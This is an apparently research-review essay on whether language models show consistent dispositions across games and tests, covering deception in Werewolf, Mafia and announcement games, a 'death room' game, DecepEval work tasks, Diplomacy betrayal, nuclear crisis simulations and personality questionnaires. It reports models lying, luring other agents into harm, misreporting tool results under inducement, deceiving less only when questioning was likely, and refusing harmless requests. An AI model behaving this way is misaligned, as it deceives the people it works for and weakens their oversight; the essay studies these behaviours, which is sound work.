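In *WOLF*, the werewolves are instructed to conceal their identities and mislead the other players, so a model that lies is doing what it was told, and one that refused would be playing badly. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, call this kind of talk "role-prescribed strategic communication". They analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, and they warn that one cannot tell from a player's role which of its statements are lies, because a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken.

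These games are better at measuring skill. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, to one argument between three players. A detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies it, and a villager must decide whom to believe. After 14,000 games between ten models, they found that a short formula predicted the results well:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

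Here p is the mafioso's chance of winning, m is its skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. If v is 1 and m exceeds d by 1, the mafioso wins 73% of the time. When the detective accused them, models playing the mafioso almost always lied by accusing the detective in return, so they differed mainly in how convincingly they lied. A leaderboard by Foaster also treats lying as a skill, giving each model one rating as a werewolf and another as a villager.

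A lack of skill can look like concealment. In 70% of the games where Llama 3.1 8B played the detective, it never revealed its role, although telling the villager was the obvious way to win. It had no reason to hide its role and probably just played badly.

### Breaking an announcement

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, players announced a move and then chose one, and nothing required them to lie. Each player made a private plan covering its intended move, its announcement and how it would react to the others. The players announced in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, but chose their moves in private. After each round, they gave trust ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

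A trial lasted ten rounds, and the researchers ran 20 trials in each of 126 conditions. In 18 of these, one of three models played one of six games against copies of itself. The other 108 mixed two models. Besides Weakest Link and the Volunteer's Dilemma, the games were:

- the Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each choose a cheap or an expensive dish
- the El Farol Bar, which is worth visiting only if fewer than half of the players go
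- the Tragedy of the Commons, in which players catch fish from a lake that collapses if they take too many
- a public-good game, in which each player starts with five tokens.

These are the percentages of announcements that each model broke when playing copies of itself:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
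| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public good | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| **Range** | **15.3 to 96.7** | **0.0 to 61.9** | **10.2 to 98.6** |

No model broke its announcements at a nearly constant rate across games. The ranking was somewhat consistent, with Llama breaking the most announcements in five of the six games and Claude the fewest in four. The average rank correlation between two games is 0.33, similar to the figures for people. But with only three models, random rankings would agree at least this well about 7% of the time.

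Splitting the variance in these 18 rates gives a similar result. Differences between models account for about 16% of it, differences between games for 35%, and the combination of model and game for 49%. Even if none of the three models had a general tendency to break announcements, the expected model share would be about 11%, so 16% is very weak evidence of a general trait. Each rate comes from 1,000 decisions, so the 49% is unlikely to be mostly noise.

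### Equal rates, opposite conduct

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke almost the same share of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but they did opposite things. In this game, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while the cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to the diner's own part of the bill, so a selfish diner will always order it. If everyone does, each diner ends up with $2, when they could all have had $3 by ordering the cheap dish.

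GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, which would have exploited anyone who believed it, and its groups earned $2 per player. Llama did the reverse, so anyone who believed it would have done better than expected. Its groups earned $2.99 per player, but the Llama players rated each other's trustworthiness at only 1.07 out of 5.

Llama's payoffs suggest that it did something similar in the El Farol Bar. Its players earned nothing and almost never went to the bar, so they must have broken their announcements by saying they would go and then staying home. Llama's high rates may therefore come partly from an odd habit of announcing the opposite of its plan, rather than from a willingness to take advantage of others.

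The private plans help separate lies from changes of mind. When GPT-5.2 and Llama broke an announcement in the Diner's Dilemma, they had nearly always planned to. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned to in only 4.5% of cases, and Claude in fewer than half. In most of the other cases, the player announced what it intended to do, heard the others and then did something else.

The planning stage may have encouraged some of these lies, because the prompt asked separately what the player would do and what it would say. Each player also saw its plan again before its final choice, which probably made it more likely to carry out a planned lie.

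### Honesty over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues found four patterns in how often models broke their announcements over time:

| Pattern | Example | Broken in first round | Broken in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 92% |
| Quick fall | Claude in the Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 21% |
| Slow fall | Claude in the Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% |
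| Rise | GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33% |

The rate at which Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in Affonso's study, broke its announcements fell very quickly, to only 6% in the second round. But Claude did not become more generous. It still ordered the expensive dish almost every time, and the only change was that it began to admit this. In the public-good game, both GPT-5.2 and Claude became much more honest, breaking fewer than a tenth of their announcements by the last round. Their payoffs imply that by then GPT-5.2 was contributing almost nothing and Claude about two of its five tokens.

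The length of the test also affects which model looks least honest. In the first round, Claude broke the most announcements of the three models in three of the six games. Over all ten rounds, it did not break the most in any game.

A model's deception rate can also depend on its partners. When one GPT-5.2 player joined four Claude players in the Diner's Dilemma and announced first, its deception rate was 21%, compared with 97% among copies of itself, but it still ordered the expensive dish. Llama did badly among Claude players, earning $0.02 per round to their $2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other players' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. If so, Llama trusts other players' announcements even though its own are unreliable.

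### Keeping quiet about a deadly room

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, tested what models do when they have information the other players need. Four agents in a Minecraft world must each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". A private message tells one agent which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to vote for a room, and they can't change their votes.

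An agent scores 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, and 0 in a room with three or more agents. It loses a point in the death room. If one agent enters the death room, the other three can each have a food room, for a total of 5 points. If everyone avoids it, two agents have to share, but the total rises to 6. A warning therefore helps the group but creates a risk that the informed agent will have to share.

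That risk was small. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and that rate varied little with how honest it had been.

Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 runs per condition, against the same mix of opponents. Three other models labelled the messages without knowing who was informed or which room was deadly, and fixed rules then sorted the informed agent's conduct into eight categories. Three of these are honest: naming the death room, calling it risky, and steering others away without giving a reason. Four are deceptive:

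- Lured: the agent proposed that another agent take the death room.
- Misled: it made a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge.
- Bluffed: it offered to take the death room itself and then went elsewhere.
- Withheld: it said nothing useful, or endorsed someone else's plan that put an agent in the death room.

The last category, mixed, is for runs with both honest and deceptive behavior. The table gives the number of runs in each category, with the three honest categories combined.

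| Model | Honest | Mixed | Lured | Misled or bluffed | Withheld | Deceptive | Deceptive, leaving out withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 9 | 100% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 2 | 34 | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 19 | 90% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 22 | 78% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 0 | 12 | 59% | 35% |
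| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6% | 6% |

Silence counts as deception here, which many people would dispute. Without the "withheld" runs, the overall rate falls from 73% to 42%, and Grok 4.6 drops from a tie for first place to sixth. Only four of the 392 runs fell into the two categories that require a false statement or a false offer. Leaving out every "withheld" run is too lenient, though, because agents in some of those runs endorsed a plan they knew would send another player to the death room.

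The models may sometimes have stayed silent out of obedience. The prompt described the information as private knowledge, and in one run Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in its private notes that revealing it might be against the rules, though no rule forbade it. In another run, Sonnet warned the others by claiming to have a gut feeling about the room, which counted as honest even though it hid how Sonnet knew. But obedience can't explain why Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another player in 44 of 49 runs, in one of which it wrote in its notes about the likely victim, "that's not my problem".

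### When someone might ask

Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. The researchers count six of the eight models as showing this collapse, although one of the six, GPT-5.6 Terra, had hardly deceived anyone to begin with. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived in most runs, but Grok's method changed. It openly misled the others in 28 of its 49 runs, usually by denying that it had the information.

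In a third version, the informed agent's instructions said that the death room was lethal and that nobody who entered would come back. Claude Opus 5's rate fell to 76%, but no other model's changed by more than ten points. The models therefore responded much more to the chance that someone would ask than to the harm their silence could do. They may have discounted that harm because they were only playing a game.

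Casey and colleagues suspect that the other agents' questions caused most of the change. Informed agents could previously stay silent, but now they had to tell the truth or lie, and most told the truth.

Another possible reason is that honesty had become more useful. In the original version, the other agents often doubted the warnings, and at least one of them entered the death room in 81% of runs where the informed agent named it. Once everyone knew an informed agent existed, somebody entered in only one of 229 honest runs. A model that cared about the others but expected them to ignore a warning might also have behaved differently in the two versions, though this would not explain why it lured them.

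### Do models keep their rank in different tests?

The best evidence comes from studies that apply one scoring rule to the same models in several settings. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, writing code, or managing long projects. In a typical deception, a model reported a successful download after the tool returned a message that the file didn't exist.

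Each task had a neutral version and one that added an incentive, such as a threat, a reward or a gap in the checking. The same judge model scored all the results and agreed with human raters on 97% of a sample of 100.

Like the studies of announcements and the death room, *DecepEval* reports no rank correlations between settings, but its published rates are enough to calculate them:

| Kinds of task compared | Neutral version | With an inducement |
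|---|---|---|
| Tool use and coding | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Tool use and long projects | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Coding and long projects | 0.75 | −0.30 |

In the neutral versions, models that deceived more in one kind of task tended to deceive more in the others. The average correlation is 0.56, well above the 0.23 that Hartshorne and May found between different tests of children's honesty. This comparison overstates the models' relative consistency, because each model's rate is an average over many tasks. With only nine models, a correlation must also reach about 0.70 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only one of the three neutral correlations is that high.

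The average falls to 0.08 with inducements. Claude Sonnet 5 had the third-lowest deception rate in tool use (36%) and the highest in coding (68%). The ranking of models in long projects is less informative, because five of the nine models deceived in at least 94% of them.

Inducements also changed how models ranked by deception rate within a single kind of task. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral long projects, the second-lowest rate, and in nearly 100% of those with an inducement, the highest.

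Four of these models also played the game with the death room, and their results are hard to reconcile with a broad trait of honesty. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in about 2% of neutral work tasks of each kind, but in 90% of its runs in the game, or 51% not counting the "withheld" category. GPT-5.6 Terra was by far the most honest model in the game, yet it deceived in 85% of long projects with an inducement. Claude Opus 5 fits a broad trait somewhat better, since it deceived in every run of the game and had the highest deception rate of the nine models in neutral long projects (58%).

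Older models show similar reversals, though the tests differ more. In *Lying to Win* (2026), models played Twenty Questions under threat of shutdown. GPT-4o never lied about its answer, while Qwen3-235B did so in 42% of games. In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated supervisor. There GPT-4o deceived in 64% of interactions and Qwen3-235B in 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

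The large gaps between models under identical conditions are still good evidence that models have dispositions of some kind. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 received the same instructions and faced the same opponents, but one warned the others in nearly every run and the other never did. Neither chance nor the prompt alone can explain that difference. Each model's behavior also varies widely, which suggests that these dispositions depend on the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, might report honestly on its own work and answer truthfully when asked, but not volunteer information that could lower its score. This fits its results so far, but nobody has tested it in a new setting.

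A model can also look honest across a narrower range of tests. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measured active and passive deception by seven models in software engineering. Some models had a much higher rate of one than the other, but Claude Opus 4.8 had low rates of both, at 3% and zero. This is encouraging evidence about Opus 4.8 in software work, but weaker evidence about its successor. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 20% of the neutral coding tasks in *DecepEval* and 64% of those with an inducement, although the difference may come from the tests as well as the models.

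## Is aggressiveness in competitive games a property of the model?

Some models are consistently more aggressive than others within one kind of competitive game, but this is weak evidence about how they will behave in another kind. Changing a single rule can also change how aggressive a model is. In simulated nuclear crises, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was by far the most restrained of three models when the game had no deadline, but about as aggressive as the others when it had one.

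### Four things called aggression

Researchers count different acts as aggression, and a selfish player has a different reason for each:

| Game | Aggressive act | When it serves a selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Daring instead of swerving | When the other player will probably swerve |
| Duopoly | Producing more than the rival | Almost always |
| Diplomacy | Sending hostile messages, attacking, betraying allies | When it gains territory |
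| Simulated crisis | Threatening or using force | When the rules reward escalation |

Suppose that two firms sell the same product, that production costs nothing, and that the price is £120 minus the total number of units. If each firm produces 30 units, the price is £60 and each earns £1,800. If one firm then raises its output to 45, the price falls to £45, and that firm earns £2,025 while its rival earns £1,350. Self-interest is therefore enough to explain why a model raises its output. Refusing to swerve in Chicken also requires betting that the other player will. A selfish but cautious model would therefore raise its output in the market game and swerve in Chicken without being inconsistent.

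### Chicken and the duopoly

In Chicken, Mammadli and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. With 300 runs per pairing, this difference is not noise, and neither model family nor size would have predicted it. Daring did not help the 8B version, which earned the least of the ten models in Chicken, while the 3B version earned the most.

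Models from the same family behaved more alike in the duopoly. The Qwen and Llama models competed aggressively, while most of the Granite and Mistral models held back their output.

Mammadli and colleagues gave each model seven disposition scores, taken from four of the games, and looked for dimensions underlying them. Two components captured 69% of the variation, which they interpret as competitiveness and trust in the opponent. But with only ten models and seven scores, two components would capture about 60% of the variation in random numbers. Some of the scores also overlap. The two duopoly scores depend on how much the model chose to produce, and the two stag hunt scores depend on how often it chose the stag. The scores in each pair have a correlation of about 0.9 in absolute value, which would raise the 69% even if behaviour in different games were unrelated.

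The published weights of the scores are more direct evidence. They imply a correlation of about 0.4 between daring in Chicken and aggressive production in the duopoly, which is near the top of the usual range for people's behaviour in two different situations. But with ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be zero or very high.

### Attack and betrayal in Diplomacy

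Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. Players negotiate and then submit their orders simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built a harness that lets ordinary language models play the game. The tested model always played France, usually against small and fairly weak models.

In a detailed comparison of four models, software rated how aggressive each model's messages were over 20 games. Qwen3 became more aggressive as the game went on, Kimi K2 started high and levelled off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed low throughout. Kimi K2 was more restrained against stronger opponents, so its aggression was partly a response to its opponents' weakness.

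In eight games per model, GPT-4o then judged whether France had kept its promises. These are the percentages that each model broke:

| Type of promise | Kimi K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 49.3 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 18.9 |
| Neutrality | 29.9 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 10.4 |
| Joint attack | 61.6 | 78.1 | 62.3 | 59.8 |
| Support for another player's units | 71.8 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 65.8 |

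Gemini broke the smallest share of every type of promise, which is some evidence of a narrow trait. The most treacherous model varied by type, with Kimi breaking the largest share of promises to leave others alone and Mistral-Small breaking the largest share of promises to help. Some of these broken promises may be due to incompetence, because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and models often submitted orders that the rules didn't allow. The judging was also only moderately reliable. When Duffy and colleagues repeated it on 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time, but much of that agreement could have been chance.

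Measured overall rates of broken promises in Diplomacy range from 35% for Gemini to 51% for Kimi. This difference is less dramatic than in stories from public matches between models, which often cast one model as a schemer and another as a pacifist. An organiser of such matches has said that models differ dramatically in how often they betray allies, but that the harness also dramatically affects their behaviour, and affects each model differently. A story from one match therefore describes how a model behaved in a particular harness.

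Prompts can also change how often a model attacks. In Diplomacy, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time under the original prompt and 24.1% of the time under a prompt that told it that holding never wins. Since players win by capturing territory, the original rate may have reflected poor play more than a peaceful disposition.

Aggressiveness may also depend on what a model can see. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, ran a game in which agents built up industry and armies while sharing a limited natural environment. The agents attacked more when they could observe their neighbours' resources.

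### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action from 30 options. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a number that the models couldn't see. A full-scale conventional assault was 80, the first use of a nuclear weapon 450, a threat against cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, so the rules rewarded aggression.

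Payne ran 21 games, nine without a specific deadline and 12 with one. These are the average levels of the actions that each model took:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much when games had a deadline. Its typical peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. It also won six of those eight games, but lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. Its restraint without a deadline was only relative, since even its lower average was close to a full-scale conventional assault.

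GPT-5.2 seems to hold back while there is time to recover and escalate when a loss is about to become final. However, Payne did not test the same story with and without a deadline, and some of the stories with deadlines directly encouraged nuclear use. One said that survival required decisive nuclear action, and another said that all options must be considered.

The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from two games played by GPT-5.2, which is a very small sample. Both games used a story about mining rights that didn't mention nuclear weapons, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both, and in one it wrote that no future turn remained in which to recover.

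Knowing which turn is the last may not be enough to trigger the change. Players in the open-ended games knew that play would stop after 40 turns, but when GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran all 40 turns and neither side escalated beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of a deadline more cleanly by adding one to a game that could end in war. Four models each played four versions of the game, 20 times per version. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, 81.3% of games with more players, 42.5% of games with communication, and every game in which the players knew there would be exactly ten periods. A deadline can therefore make all models act alike, so GPT-5.2's response to one may not be distinctive.

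The models did differ in the versions without a deadline. GPT-5 went to war in 77 of its 80 games, and therefore in at least 17 of its 20 games with communication. The other three models went to war in at most 17 of their 60 games with communication. Within this one game, GPT-5 was belligerent across quite different conditions.

### Characters and accidents

Payne calls Claude a calculating hawk, GPT-5.2 Jekyll and Hyde, and Gemini a madman. The madman label partly reflects the prompt, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, but Claude also wrote about using that reputation when it played the same leader.

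Some measured differences support the labels. Gemini's actions matched its announcements in 50% of turns, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2. Claude peaked at 850, the threat against cities, in ten of 14 games and never went higher. This limit held with and without deadlines, but nobody has tested it in a different simulation.

The most alarming outcomes are less informative. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level of escalation, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but only once.

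### The same model in other nuclear tests

If GPT-5.2 escalates to avoid certain defeat, it should hold back when it is winning. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests this. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the final round of a fictional contest, against an opponent that could not retaliate. The country was losing, tied, or so far ahead that it would win without a nuclear strike. The models were told that this was an academic game and that the country's leaders expected to win.

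GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of each version, including the version in which it had no need to. This counts against the idea that it abandons restraint only when facing defeat. It might instead escalate whenever doing so on the final turn guarantees a win, but the lack of any retaliation could also explain the result.

In a third test, GPT-5.2 almost never recommended a nuclear attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crisis scenarios, choosing from five options that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

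| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| One recommendation to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Crisis game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Crisis game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Final round, with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the language and version |

The percentages aren't fully comparable, because longer games offer more chances to use a nuclear weapon. But they vary so widely that no single rate could describe GPT-5.2's willingness to use one.

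Claude Opus 4.6 has a better-supported conditional profile. These are its launch rates in Touchent's test, in per cent, with 30 runs for each figure:

| Position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 90 | 43 | 57 | 57 |
| Level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Winning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Launch rates varied by language, but in every language Opus launched most often when it was losing and never when it was winning. All four versions used the same scenario, so it is unknown whether this pattern extends to other crises.

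Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to language. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When Sonnet was winning in English runs, Touchent raised its launch rate from 40% to 93% just by telling it to do all its analysis in English. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

### Advising different countries

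The country a model advises can matter as much as the choice of model. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time on average when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Averaged over countries, the models' rates ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. The differences between countries may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias. In a sample of answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

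The models' ranking by how often they chose nuclear options was fairly stable across countries. GLM chose them most often for eight of the nine countries, and ERNIE least often for five. This is good evidence that GLM has a narrow tendency to recommend nuclear threats, even though its individual answers were erratic. When a question was run five times, GLM gave the same answer every time for only 31% of questions, compared with 43% for the models overall.

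The order did not carry over to other nuclear decisions. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58% of its answers), but it rejected cooperation on arms control 69% of the time, almost as often as GLM. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A model's record in these crises is therefore a fair guide to how it would advise another country in a similar crisis, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the model would recommend a treaty.

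## Do a model's answers to personality questionnaires predict its behaviour?

Models usually describe themselves similarly from one run to the next, but their self-descriptions have predicted their behaviour poorly. In a test of 25 models, the average correlation between how models described themselves and how people rated their replies was only 0.09. Questions about one specific act predict behaviour better, though sometimes only because the model's answers are still in its context when it acts.

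### Giving a questionnaire to a model

The most common questionnaires measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "tends to find fault with others". People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, and their score for a trait is the average over eight to ten statements. Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, so the scorer reverses the scale. Agreeing that you tend to find fault with others lowers your agreeableness score.

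To test a model, a researcher puts each statement and the five options into a prompt, and software reads the number in the reply. The researcher can start a new conversation for each statement or present them all in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers.

Models often refuse to answer personality questions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) found that eight models refused 54% of the questions in the Big Five Inventory when they could reply freely, and 31% when they had to pick an option. Reversing the order of the options changed 62% of the answers.

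Lee and colleagues wrote 8,000 scenario questions as an alternative. In one, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The models refused only about 3% of these questions, and reversing the options changed about 30% of the answers. Each description of an extraverted tendency had five scenarios, and 53% of the time a model's answers split three to two between extraverted and introverted options. Coin tosses would split this way 62.5% of the time, so a model's choice in one scenario only weakly predicted its choice in another.

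### What reliability and validity require

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives similar scores when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers can check this by repeating it. They can also check its internal consistency, which is whether answers to different statements about the same trait rise and fall together. The usual measure for k statements is Cronbach's alpha:

α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of their total)

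Suppose a questionnaire has two statements, and the scores on each have a variance of 1. If the two scores always move together, their total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 1. If they are unrelated, their total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0.

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For predicting behaviour, the most relevant kind of validity is criterion validity, which means that the scores agree with an independent measure, such as the respondent's behaviour. Very unreliable scores can't predict anything well, but reliable scores can still be invalid. For example, a model could consistently describe itself as helpful and calm regardless of how it behaves in a game.

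*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that reliability is easy to measure in a model because researchers can ask the same question as often as they like. The paper compares tests of models with economists' surveys of how much people would pay for something. Those surveys have criterion validity if people later pay what they said they would. The paper argues that this kind of validity has no direct equivalent for a model with nothing at stake. But researchers can still compare a model's answers with its behaviour in a task.

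### Do the answers stay the same?

Repeated answers are consistent enough to identify the model that gave them. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in English and five times in Chinese. Statistical classifiers trained on the other runs identified the model behind a new set of answers 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Classifiers trained on English answers identified models from their Chinese answers up to 78% of the time.

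The pattern of unanswered questions alone was enough to identify the right model at least two-thirds of the time. After up to five attempts at each question, DeepSeek-V3.2 had given no valid answer to 38% of them, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They used their test, PERSIST, to collect over two million responses from 25 open-weight models. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, with the questions in 250 different orders and 100 different wordings. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to individual questions had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. For comparison, a model that gives its usual answer nine times in ten, and otherwise moves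 by one point, has a standard deviation of about 0.3.

Larger models' answers varied less than smaller models' did. The order of the questions mattered only when the model could see its earlier answers, so the effect comes from earlier answers influencing later ones. Seeing those answers made the four largest models more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. Rewording the questions made the four largest models' answers vary more than reordering them did. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the statements to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but this did not make the answers more consistent.

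These results are compatible with those of Shao and colleagues, who mostly measured repeat stability. They asked each question in a new conversation and kept the wording the same within each language. Identifying a model is also easier than measuring its traits precisely, because small differences add up over 157 questions even if some answers change. Trait scores should also vary less than single answers. The average of nine answers that each have a standard deviation of 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.1 if their errors are independent, which they may not be if the model can see its earlier answers.

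Changing the situation can have much larger effects. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four models a Big Five questionnaire scored out of 60 per trait, then repeated it with prompts that placed the model in one of six locations or described one of six life events. Scores under neutral conditions barely varied over five trials. When the prompt described a recent divorce, GPT-4o Mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6.

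The harness also mattered. GPT-4o Mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about two points in settings such as homes and restaurants. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

A model has never been married, so a prompt about its divorce in effect asks it to play a divorced person. Its new answers may describe that character well, which would make them poor evidence that the model's usual disposition is unstable. But games also put models in a situation and often give them a role, so scores from a neutral questionnaire may not apply to games either.

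### Do Big Five scores predict behaviour?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-control. They then tested the models on four kinds of behaviour, in separate conversations:

- Risk-taking: how many of 32 cards a model turned over, when some cards earned points and others lost them.
- Social bias: how strongly it associated different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
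- Honesty: whether its stated confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it stayed equally confident when reviewing its answer.
- Sycophancy: whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing that a user disagreed.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model that clearly did better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

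Post-training made models' Big Five answers about 40% less variable and strengthened the relationships between traits. It may therefore teach models to describe themselves consistently without making them behave as they describe. Similarly, giving models an agreeable character greatly increased their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on their sycophancy.

This may not be a failure of self-report in general. Models may differ from one another in ways that human traits don't describe. The questions may also have been too broad, since even in people the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific act rarely exceeds 0.20.

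### A questionnaire about models' own habits

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested the first objection by writing 300 questions about things models often do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, each with an alpha of at least 0.93, so the questionnaire was very reliable.

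The models then replied to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these 2,500 replies, and three language models acting as judges rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-description and people's ratings | People's ratings and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
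| Deference (staying in scope, withholding judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated replies) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.51** |

At a correlation of 0.09, a model whose self-rating on a trait is in the upper half has about a 53% chance of being in the upper half of people's ratings. Noise in people's ratings can't explain most of the mismatch between the two. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, but even after correcting for noise, the correlations for every trait except verbosity are between −0.18 and 0.26.

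Guardedness is the most informative trait because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity looks like an exception, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and models' descriptions of their own verbosity barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

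The format of the questions may be part of the problem. Contreras asked about the same tendencies using both statements and short scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

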